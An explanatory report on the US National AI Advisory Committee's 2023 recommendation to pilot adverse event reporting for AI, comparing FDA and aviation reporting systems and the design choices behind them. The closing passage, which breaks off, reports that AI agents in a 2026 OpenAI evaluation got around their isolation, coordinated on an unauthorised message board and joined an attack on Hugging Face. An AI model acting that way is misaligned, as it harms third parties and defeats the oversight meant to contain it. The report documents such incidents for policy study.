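# The US National AI Advisory Committee's 2023 recommendation on adverse event reporting for AI

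## What the committee recommended and why

In November 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress set up to advise the US President on artificial intelligence, recommended that the federal government pilot an adverse event reporting system for AI. The companies that develop AI, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it could report harm that occurs after an AI system's release to the government. US agencies have collected similar reports about medicines and aviation for decades, but no federal system covered AI as a whole. The committee argued that AI's risks were hard to regulate because they were poorly understood.

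### The committee and its authority

According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Congress created NAIAC through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the Commerce Department administers it. The committee first met in May 2022. NAIAC's membership page lists 25 people whose terms covered November 2023. Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, was chair, and James Manyika of Google was vice chair. Other members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce. Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, and Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society were also members. Seven members held university posts.

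Several companies that build the AI systems whose failures would be reported had employees on the committee. This is mild evidence that the industry could accept the general idea, but it doesn't commit any member's employer to file reports.

The recommendation does not bind the government, and a President is free to ignore it. NAIAC's legal duty is to advise the White House and its National AI Initiative Office, as members of the committee noted in *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* (2023), an explanatory guide published that July. NIST's *NAIAC* archive separates the committee's formal recommendations from its "non-decisional" documents, such as findings, statements and guides. The adverse event proposal is a formal recommendation, the strongest kind of document NAIAC can issue.

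### Adverse events and how reporting differs from testing

An adverse event is a harmful event linked to the use of a product, whether or not anyone has shown that the product caused it. The term is most common in medicine. If a patient has a seizure the day after taking a new drug, the seizure counts as an adverse event immediately, and investigators can look into whether the drug caused it once they have more cases to compare.

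AI policy texts use "incident" more often than "adverse event", and they use it loosely. For example, two volunteer-run databases have different criteria for what they include. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the AI Incident Database accepts real-world harms or near harms that AI systems caused, while the AIAAIC repository also accepts "controversies" relating to AI. A near harm, or near miss, is an event that could have hurt someone but did not, such as a medical chatbot giving a wrong dosage that a nurse catches in time.

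*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 conference paper from Stanford by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, defines an adverse event reporting system as a passive monitoring scheme, run by or with government, that centrally collects specified information about events from mandated or voluntary reporters. One of the paper's four authors, Daniel Ho, sat on NAIAC, but the paper came two years after the recommendation and its details are not the committee's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls the same kind of system a "proactive monitoring system". It is proactive in that an agency opens a standing channel for reports before it knows what will go wrong, and passive in that the agency then depends on somebody noticing harm and reporting it.

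That dependence separates reporting from the better-known tools of AI regulation. In pre-release testing, developers or outside evaluators look for faults, and they mostly find the ones they thought to look for. A licensing scheme lets only qualified parties carry out an activity, such as a very large training run. Auditors check a system against a standard, as in the bias audits New York City requires for automated tools used in employment decisions. To make an adverse event report, a person who knows that something bad has happened writes it down and sends it in, without needing a standard or anyone's permission.

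The July 2023 guide by members of NAIAC listed ten kinds of regulatory intervention, from registration to subsidies, but not adverse event reporting. It did mention that premarket approval, in which a government clears a product before sale, may come with monitoring afterwards. Four months later, the committee recommended a form of that monitoring without premarket approval.

### The recommendation

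The committee summarised its recommendation, *Improve Monitoring of Emerging Risks from AI through Adverse Event Reporting*, in NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). It said that a "complete and accurate assessment of AI risks" is essential to the country's security, economic and democratic interests. It added that the emerging risks of advanced AI models are not well understood, which makes it difficult to regulate against the harm they might do. It therefore recommended that the federal government pilot a system for developers, deployers and users to report "harmful post-deployment events stemming from AI systems".

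If only developers could report adverse events, the government would learn about just those the companies had noticed and chosen to pass on. A hospital that uses a model in its scheduling software, or a tenant rejected by a landlord's screening tool, may know a great deal about the model's effects that its developer doesn't.

The word "allow" describes an opportunity to report, and the summary mentions no duty or penalty. The phrase about harmful events leaves out near misses, and "stemming from" suggests a causal link that a reporter would often be unable to show. On a strict reading, the system would reject ambiguous cases, which are the ones where comparing many reports is most useful. The committee probably did not intend that, because it borrowed the term "adverse event" from a field where suspicion is enough to justify a report.

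The summary does not specify a lead agency, duration, budget or confidentiality rule. Later authors have made proposals on all four.

### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the case for the pilot has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Sound policy needs an accurate picture of AI's risks.
2. The risks of advanced models are poorly understood.
3. Some of those risks appear only once people are using a system.
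4. People who see the harm have no common place to report it.
5. So the federal government should pilot one.

The committee's summary says that an accurate picture is needed and that understanding is currently lacking, and it recommends a pilot. The reasoning that connects these points is implicit in the recommendation, since a channel for post-deployment reports makes little sense unless deployment reveals something new that existing channels miss.

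Policy needs good information because a government that is wrong about which harm is serious can choose a tool that makes the serious one worse. The July guide gives the example of a tax on energy-intensive computing. A government might adopt the tax if the concern is pollution, but it could backfire if the concern is that AI systems make too many mistakes, because examining and correcting those systems takes computing power.

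Reporting can contribute to an accurate picture, but not a "complete" one, because a count of reports is little help in judging risk without a base rate, meaning a figure for how much people use the product. Forty complaints about a chatbot with a thousand users would be alarming, but forty about one with a hundred million might not be. Gailmard and colleagues list missing usage data among the problems that their own proposal leaves unresolved.

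The committee could point to its own recent work to show how poorly people understood the risks. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), a set of findings from October, covered risks ranging from unintentional bias in decision-making algorithms to job losses and threats to global security. The same month, the committee issued a statement that arguments about existential risk should not detract from addressing existing risks. The July guide described the relative importance of the various harms as "fiercely contested". A record of real events would help with part of that dispute, because it could show which everyday harms are common and reveal unfamiliar ones, but it would do much less to settle arguments about catastrophes that have never happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites the committee on the use of reporting to reveal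 novel risks.

The claim that some risks appear only in use has good support. Gailmard and colleagues point out that general-purpose models behave unpredictably in real settings, and that other firms then fine-tune them (train them further for a particular job). Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety features or degrade its performance, and the original developer's tests took place before any of this. The paper also lists harms that plaintiffs have alleged in court: wrongful denials of insurance claims for critical care, a chatbot that recommended violence, and price-fixing in rental markets. Each alleged harm depends on where and how somebody used the system. Monitoring after release was still hard enough in 2026 that NIST published a report on it, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026).

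The premise that there was no common place to report is the most open to doubt. Taken literally, it was false, because the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both accepted submissions from anyone. By 5 May 2024 they held 657 and 905 incidents respectively. Some sectors also had official channels, such as the Food and Drug Administration's for medical devices, including those that contain AI.

The premise is better supported in a narrower form, which is that the US lacked an official channel for reporting incidents across AI in general, with some prospect of getting reports from the companies themselves. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) reports that no US government agency kept a public database of AI incidents at the end of 2022, and that existing collections relied on volunteers gathering public reports. Little had changed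 by May 2024, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Pass the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) that there was no process for tracking AI failures systematically. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) describes a monitoring effort driven by civil society, with limited capacity and restricted access to company information.

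But the volunteer databases also point to a weakness in the case for the pilot. They were open to everyone and offered reporters no incentive, and after years of operation each held fewer than a thousand entries. If people who know of harm stay silent because they gain nothing by speaking, or because they fear the consequences, a new place to report will not change much. Companies have a legal reason to stay silent. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that reporting could lead to litigation, and favoured a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. A representative of the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, argued the opposite, saying that a company that took part in safety monitoring and acted on what it learned would have documented evidence of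 due diligence to show a court. That is a fair point for a company that has already decided to take part, but less reassuring to one that is still deciding whether to put a failure in writing.

### Why ask for a pilot

A pilot is one way to find out whether anyone would submit reports, and it requires much less of the government than a permanent or mandatory system. NAIAC advises the President and cannot make binding rules, which agencies issue under authority delegated by Congress. A legal duty to report would have to specify who must report what, by when, and the penalties for failing to do so. A pilot can begin with a form, a small staff and voluntary participants, and the staff can revise the form if the early reports are unusable. If the pilot fails, the government can end it without repealing anything.

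The committee had recommended a pilot before. In its first-year report, from May 2023, it proposed that at least three agencies apply NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and report what they had learned within a year. The adverse event pilot did not have to follow those terms, but they show the scale on which the committee had been thinking. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) later made a similar case for starting small, noting that such systems do not necessarily require massive new spending or new agencies and that governments can expand them over time.

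A small pilot is least likely to catch the rare, severe events that a government most wants to hear about. A low number of reports would also be hard to interpret. It might mean that AI was doing little harm, or that hardly anyone had heard of the pilot.

### The Rapid Response Team and the executive order

One month earlier, in *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), the committee had proposed another body to track incidents, an AI Lead Rapid Response Team led by the Commerce Department with support from the Defense or Energy departments. The team would catalogue incidents, record vulnerabilities, test models and recommend fixes. It would also keep an up-to-date list of alerts about problems such as deepfake videos in circulation or systems that inadvertently leak user information. Some of its work would be classified. The committee praised the existing AI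 incident databases as a step forward but dismissed them, along with other voluntary efforts, as "piecemeal".

NAIAC modelled this team on a precedent from cybersecurity. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre. The committee wanted to repeat the arrangement because it had produced a working team within several months. Such a team mainly handles flaws. Its engineers confirm that a flaw exists, then help the vendor repair it. Adverse event reporting starts from harm, and much of its value comes from patterns that no single report reveals. A response team is well suited to dealing with a leaked password file, but a reporting system is better suited to a slow accumulation of complaints that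 a benefits system turns away eligible applicants, since there may be no single flaw to patch. Both proposals involve cataloguing incidents, and the committee's summaries in the *Year-Two Insights Report* do not explain how the two would fit together.

Between the two recommendations, on 30 October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the President powers over private industry, to make companies share AI test results with the government. Many people criticised this use of the Act, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*. The committee's pilot would have added reports of problems that other people encountered after developers had run their tests. As summarised, the pilot did not need to compel anyone to report.

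The committee returned to the subject in December 2023, when NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed possible tasks for the institute that the government was establishing inside NIST. One was to explore a "safe harbor" or "test bed" for sharing information about adverse events, among other things. A safe harbor protects people who report in good faith from some penalties or liability, so it bears directly on the companies' reason for silence. The suggestion takes up one line in a list, and the committee did not specify whom the safe harbor would protect, or from what.

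## How drug, device and aviation reporting work, and what carries over to AI

Most adverse event reports in medicine concern a product, while aviation reports often concern something the reporter did. Pilots who report their own mistakes can avoid some penalties under a form of safe harbor. AI incidents could lead to both kinds of report.

### A drug report

If a patient has a seizure the day after starting a new drug, the patient, a relative or a doctor can report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale in the US, on a form from its MedWatch programme. They can also tell the manufacturer. The law does not require them to do either, although health professionals must report certain events after vaccinations. According to Gailmard and colleagues, drug companies have had to report adverse reactions since 1962. They must also pass on certain events that the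 public reports to them.

A problem can count as an adverse event even if the patient did not take the drug as directed. Under the FDA's (2024) guidance for its own reviewers, adverse events include overdoses, abuse, withdrawal symptoms and a drug's failure to work.

The report then goes into a database. For drugs, this was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which held about 24 million reports by the FDA's count. In March 2026 the agency replaced it with a broader Adverse Event Monitoring System. FAERS coded events with a standard medical dictionary, so analysts could count one doctor's "convulsion" together with another's "seizure".

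Reviewers screen incoming reports on most new drugs every week for the first three years after approval. They look for serious events not listed on the drug's label, and for known ones that are reported unusually often. If a report lacks the detail needed to assess it, they may ask the reporter for test results or a list of the patient's other medicines.

Reviewers also search the database for disproportionality, meaning that an event makes up a larger share of reports on one drug than on others. If seizures accounted for 6% of reports on the new drug and 1% of reports on everything else, the drug would deserve a closer look. The method is useful because reviewers don't need to know how many people take each drug. But it only produces a hypothesis, and the FDA warns that a drug with no such excess may still have a safety problem.

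The FDA calls a possible link between a drug and a harm a signal when the evidence is strong enough to justify checking. According to the agency's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, it can respond by requiring a new label or a risk-management programme, gathering more data, having the drug suspended or withdrawn from sale, or taking no action. The FDA's list for January to March 2026 contained 20 potential signals. By 4 June the agency had closed two without action, including a possible link between seizures and Beyfortus, an antibody that protects infants against a respiratory virus. It was still evaluating the other 18.

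### A device report

The rules for medical devices require more parties to report. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, a manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals and nursing homes must report suspected device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices are exempt. Patients and clinicians can file voluntary reports through MedWatch.

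Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The device rules therefore cover some near misses, which the committee's wording for AI left out.

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. It has stored them in a database called MAUDE, which it planned to merge into the new monitoring system by the end of May 2026. A serious enough problem can lead to a recall.

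### An aviation report

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, descends to the wrong altitude and passes too close to another aircraft. Nobody is hurt, and perhaps nobody else notices. The pilot can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that licenses pilots. Reporting is voluntary and open to anyone, including mechanics and flight attendants.

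The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles a pilot's report. The form includes a strip with the pilot's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts also delete anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the report. After the identities are removed, NASA promptly passes urgent hazards to the FAA. It also publishes periodic findings for the whole industry.

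If the FAA later learns of the same mistake from another source, the pilot can produce the receipt. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
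- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

NASA does not keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential. It forwards them to the authorities with the names attached. Its examples of crimes are hijacking, bomb threats and drug running.

This protection is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. Gailmard and colleagues list the system as shielding reporters from both civil liability and FAA enforcement, but in its document the FAA waives only its own penalties and does not mention lawsuits.

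### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA started its aviation safety reporting programme in April 1975. The investigation of a 1974 airline crash had shown that people in aviation were not sharing safety information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. That August, the FAA agreed that NASA would take over the reports, because it expected people to report more if another body guaranteed their anonymity. The FAA can take away the licence of a pilot who admits a mistake. NASA has no such power, and it bars the system's analysts from having ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

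A patient who reports a seizure is not admitting wrongdoing. The FDA needs to know which product was involved, so removing the manufacturer's name from the report would defeat its purpose. The agency also needs the legal authority to make reluctant manufacturers report.

A user harmed by a chatbot is in much the same position as the patient, while an engineer who discovers that their own team shipped a faulty model is closer to the pilot. AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to obtain the waiver, which suggests that protection can overcome the reluctance to report. But the FAA could offer that protection because pilots feared punishment by the FAA itself. An AI company may worry more about private lawsuits, which an agency's promise not to punish it would not prevent.

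### Where the analogy weakens

Drugs and aircraft have approved uses, trained people around them and a regulator with power to act. General-purpose AI often has none of these.

When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves a label that lists the drug's approved uses and known reactions, and reviewers can compare each new report with that label. A general-purpose AI model may draft a contract for one user and discuss chest pain with the next, and developers usually publish lists of forbidden uses rather than approved ones. An analyst would therefore have no agreed baseline for deciding whether a failure was unexpected.

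Identifying which product a report is about would also be harder for AI. This is already a problem for drugs, because people who take a generic version often report it under the brand name. A customer using a bank's chatbot may not know which company's model it runs on, let alone which version it used that day.

Doctors and pilots are trained to recognize when something is abnormal and can describe it. Most AI users have no such training, and some never learn that AI was involved. A tenant rejected by a screening tool may see only the rejection letter. The difference is one of degree, because patients and relatives without medical training also file MedWatch reports.

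The lack of a regulator is probably the most serious gap. Gailmard and colleagues note that several agencies can already act against unsafe or deceptive products that contain AI, and they would send reports of AI failures in medical devices to the FDA and those in aviation to NASA's system. A general-purpose chatbot used at home would fall to the Federal Trade Commission, if to any agency. NASA's example shows that the organization collecting reports doesn't need regulatory power, but aviation still needs the FAA to fix the hazards.

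Money is also a constraint. The FDA says its older databases handled about six million reports a year and cost around $37 million a year to run. The US AI Safety Institute's entire budget for 2024 was $10 million.

### How the FDA's system copes with AI devices

AI-enabled medical devices are a favourable test of the analogy, because the FDA authorises them for stated uses, clinicians operate most of them and the agency can act when they fail. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023. Its summary gives about 950 devices, but the final dataset contained 823, linked to 943 reports in MAUDE.

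Two products drew 63% of the reports: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose monitor sold to consumers (275). The researchers state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%, but this conflicts with their table, in which the four most-reported types of product account for 82%. They caution that the two leading products may have more reports because their manufacturers report more diligently, not because the products are worse.

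Many reports lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger for AI devices than for devices in general:

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The categories could also mislead. Two reports were listed as deaths, though the reporter did not link the death to the device in either case. Another was listed as an injury after heart-scan software seemed to have missed a patient's disease, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst.

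Better forms would fix some of this, but they would not help with failures that are invisible in any single case. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nothing has necessarily gone wrong, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to a hundred patients and only 30 of them are ill, the software is badly miscalibrated, but no individual doctor would have had an event to report. Doctors would also have no single event to report when a tool gradually becomes less accurate because the patients it is used on have changed, or when they find a tool useless and quietly ignore it.

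Babic and colleagues conclude that the existing system is insufficient for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective. They suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on significant changes to training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. The problem extends beyond medicine. A hiring tool biased against older applicants produces rejections that each look ordinary, and someone has to compare them to see the pattern.

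Later research gives further reason for doubt. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices and found no reports or notices for 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, and for 22 of those recalls the researchers found no report or notice that could have served as a warning. They matched records by name, so they may have missed some.

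*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 5.2% of AI devices had adverse event reports, a lower share than for comparable devices without AI. This could mean that AI devices are safer, or that their failures are harder to notice.

### Counts, rates and unreported events

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years it was on the market before the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, and at least 100 afterward.

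The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the AI made surgery more dangerous. The reports are unconfirmed, the second period is longer, and surgeons may have used the system far more often. According to Babel, TruDi's current owner says the reports show only that the device was in the operating room. Two stroke victims who are suing allege that the AI contributed to their injuries.

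An invented example shows how far a count can mislead. Suppose that people file 40 reports of harm about model A and 10 about model B:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Sessions | 100 million | 5 million |
| Reports per million sessions | 0.4 | 2 |
| Share of harmful events that people report | 10% | 50% |
| Actual harmful events | 400 | 20 |
| Actual events per million sessions | 4 | 4 |

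Model A has four times as many reports as model B, but model B has five times as many reports per session. After adjusting for unreported events, the two are equally harmful. The true rate is the number of reports divided by both the number of sessions and the share of harmful events reported, so the result depends heavily on that share. If people reported only 5% of model A's harmful events, its true rate would be 8 per million sessions, twice that of model B.

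A developer could supply the number of sessions. The share of events reported is much harder to find, because the database does not include unreported events. Someone would have to measure harm independently, for example by reviewing a random sample of sessions, and compare the result with the reports. The FDA likewise states that it cannot determine how common a medical device event is from reports alone.

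Reports are much better at revealing harms that nobody anticipated, because this doesn't require a base rate. The FDA may open an investigation after a single report that a contaminated drug caused serious harm. In the data that Babic and colleagues studied, one heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, both from users who said it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody could calculate from two reports how often the alerts fail, but a hospital that relies on them would want to know that they can fail.

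## The choices in designing a reporting system for AI

In its summary, the committee said who could report and, loosely, what they could report, but left most other design questions open. Later researchers have tried to answer them. Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of US reporting systems in public health, transport and digital safety. They then compared 11 systems on features such as legal protection and public access, but not on how much harm each prevented. Daniel Ho, the co-author who sat on NAIAC, also co-chaired its working group on rights, trust and safety, according to NAIAC (2025).

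Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim drew on nine US industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system along seven dimensions:

- its policy goal;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether the incidents concern safety, rights or security;
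- how far the danger had progressed, from a latent hazard to a near miss to actual harm;
- whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary;
- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous; and
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information or taking enforcement action.

A reporting system's goal constrains the other design choices. A system can help people learn from failures or hold someone responsible for them, but Wei and Heim say few systems do both, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. NAIAC wanted the government to understand emerging risks, which is a learning goal. Most later proposals add legal duties, which are more typical of systems meant to hold companies accountable.

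### Which events count

NAIAC's phrase, "harmful post-deployment events stemming from AI systems", sets no minimum severity, so a chatbot's rude reply and a fatal error in a hospital could both qualify.

Gailmard and colleagues would start with a short list of severe events: safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behaviour and security breaches. They argue that broad criteria produce inconsistent reports and make the serious ones harder to find. The list could grow as the agency gained experience, and lawmakers could give the rules an expiry date or require periodic reviews. California has amended its data breach law several times, for example to cover biometric identifiers.

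A narrow list would miss harms that are small in each case but widespread, such as bias. The paper acknowledges that its focus on severe events does not make existing risks like bias less important. NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024), to which Ho contributed, counted bias and discrimination as safety problems and warned against concentrating on one kind of risk at the expense of others. It did not discuss adverse event reporting, but a system that accepted only reports of catastrophes would fit poorly with its advice. For medical devices that use generative AI, advisers to the FDA recommended a central database that would accept reports of bias and hallucination (false output presented as fact), according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

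Adding bias to the list would only partly solve the problem, because most victims of a biased tool would not know they had anything to report. Audits and company data are better suited to finding bias.

Whether a system accepts near misses also affects how many reports it receives. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a system limited to actual harm would exclude about four in five. They suggest letting people report near misses, usually voluntarily and without punishment, but warn that ordinary product complaints could overwhelm a system that accepts reports of every flaw.

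Whatever the scope, vague definitions make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. When the US road safety regulator did not make clear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same defects. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

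### Who reports

Developers, deployers and users could all report under NAIAC's proposal. Read literally, that list omits people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it, such as a rental applicant rejected by a landlord who used a tenant-screening tool.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes three channels: mandatory reporting by organisations, voluntary reporting by organisations and individuals, and "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdog groups. Dixon and Frase argue that each channel misses events when used alone. Companies with no duty to report may stay silent, while a mandate covers only the harms its drafters anticipated. Citizens can report unfamiliar harms but can't be relied on to catch everything. The Federation of American Scientists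 similarly says that existing databases mostly collect incidents from the news and probably capture a small fraction of the total.

Aviation offers some evidence for using many sources. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%.

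A government website for the public might attract few reports by itself. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. People harmed by AI may also complain first to the company whose app they were using. An AI reporting system would therefore depend on companies recording those complaints and passing on the serious ones. China already requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems.

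### What is compulsory

Wei and Heim describe NAIAC's recommendation as following the FDA's voluntary systems. Later proposals combine duties with voluntary reporting:

| Proposal | Compulsory | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| NAIAC (as summarised) | Nothing | Harmful events, from developers, deployers and users |
| Gailmard and colleagues | Narrowly defined severe events, from the main AI developers | Less severe harms, and reports from other companies and users |
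| Dixon and Frase | Incidents that a later assessment would define | Other incidents, with a separate channel for the public |
| The Future Society, in Bloomberg Government | Deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Near misses and operational failures |

The case for making some reporting mandatory rests largely on the poor record of some voluntary systems. Dixon and Frase blame voluntary reporting for low numbers of reports in healthcare. The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's voluntary system, with NASA again collecting the reports, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part. AI companies may be no more willing to participate. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical information, and that the industry has almost no unions, which help run some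 of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

In a Stanford HAI brief, Gailmard, Spence and Ho draw a lesson from social media. Platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, and policymakers were largely unaware of the risks until crises emerged, such as harm to users' mental health.

Mandates may also change how companies behave. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The threat of disclosure may have led companies to improve their security.

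Adam Thierer objects that sweeping requirements would burden companies and yield little useful information. He prefers to focus on specific capabilities. The other proposals also limit compulsory reporting, but they do so by requiring reports only for serious events. The main difference is that his approach bases the duty to report on what a system can do, while theirs base it on what happened. If a person died after an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, the Future Society's list would require a report, but a rule limited to dangerous capabilities might not.

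A mandate also needs a deadline. Driverless-car developers must report crashes within a day, and a 2022 federal law set a 72-hour limit for critical infrastructure companies to report significant cyber incidents. AI failures can take much longer to explain, so Wei and Heim suggest that companies send a short notice soon after discovering a severe incident and add the results of their investigation later.

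Dixon and Frase left the definition of a reportable incident to future work. Their research centre has continued to favour mandatory reporting. *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a later report from the centre that also called for comprehensive tracking.

### How reporters are protected

The only protection NAIAC is known to have suggested is a "safe harbor", which it mentioned in December 2023 but did not define. Gailmard and colleagues describe one in more detail. Under their version, a company that reported promptly and openly would avoid punitive enforcement unless it had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. They also propose rewarding participants with industry-wide data or technical support.

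Like the FAA's waiver, that protection would not stop the private lawsuits that Thierer fears. The Future Society replies that taking part is evidence of due care, but this works only for a company that also fixes the problem. If a company reported a dangerous fault and did nothing, its report would help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about the fault.

Liability appears to affect reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law prevented opposing lawyers from obtaining their reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would weaken even a mandatory system.

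Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself while letting them prove the same facts by other means. This would answer much of Thierer's objection. But the company's own account may be the best evidence a victim can get, because outsiders have little access to the inner workings of AI systems.

Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, gives companies a different reason to cooperate. He argues in Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame the most responsible companies for harm the least responsible company causes. His argument may persuade a company with a good safety record, but it gives a careless competitor no reason to report.

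Individual employees need protection from their employers as well as from the government. Anonymity helps, but it makes a report harder to investigate because nobody can ask the reporter questions. NASA compromises by letting analysts contact the pilot before they remove the strip that identifies the pilot and send it back. Companies that report under a mandate generally have to identify themselves.

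### Who receives the reports, and who can see them

NAIAC's summary does not assign the reports to any agency, or to the rapid response team that the committee had proposed a month earlier.

Gailmard and colleagues would use existing agencies where possible, coordinated by a central office or a team from several agencies. A central desk could take in reports and pass them to the agency with the relevant expertise, so the person reporting wouldn't have to work out which agency is responsible. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already works this way, sending pollution reports to the Environmental Protection Agency and rail accident reports to the railroad regulator.

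Without coordination, reporting rules can multiply. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Dixon and Frase worry more about incompatible data. For example, US states adopted a common list of serious medical events in different ways, which made national figures difficult to compile. Dixon and Frase want the federal government to set minimum requirements that each agency could adapt.

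Who should run the central desk depends on the system's goal. A regulator suits a system meant to hold companies accountable. For a system meant to help people learn from incidents, NASA's role in aviation shows the advantage of a recipient that cannot punish reporters. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may avoid soliciting reports that make its own work look bad. Dixon and Frase would add an independent board to investigate serious AI incidents, modelled on the one that investigates transport accidents. They also suggest that AI systems carry an equivalent of a flight recorder, which could save technical data from the moment of failure.

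Public access would let outsiders find problems the agency had missed. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a project academic researchers began in 1998. It identified harmful reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that neither clinical trials nor passive monitoring had detected, and its work led to changes in drug labels. All 11 systems they compared give the public some access, though several release only summaries or anonymised reports.

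AI incident reports may contain trade secrets or private conversations, and a detailed account of a security flaw could help attackers. Cybersecurity researchers often tell the developer about a flaw first and wait to publish until the developer has fixed it. That is harder with AI because, as Wei and Heim point out, developers cannot always patch a model's unsafe behaviour as they would a software bug. An agency might have to withhold technical details for much longer while still warning the public about the harm.

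### Testing the definitions on a break-in and a chatbot

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

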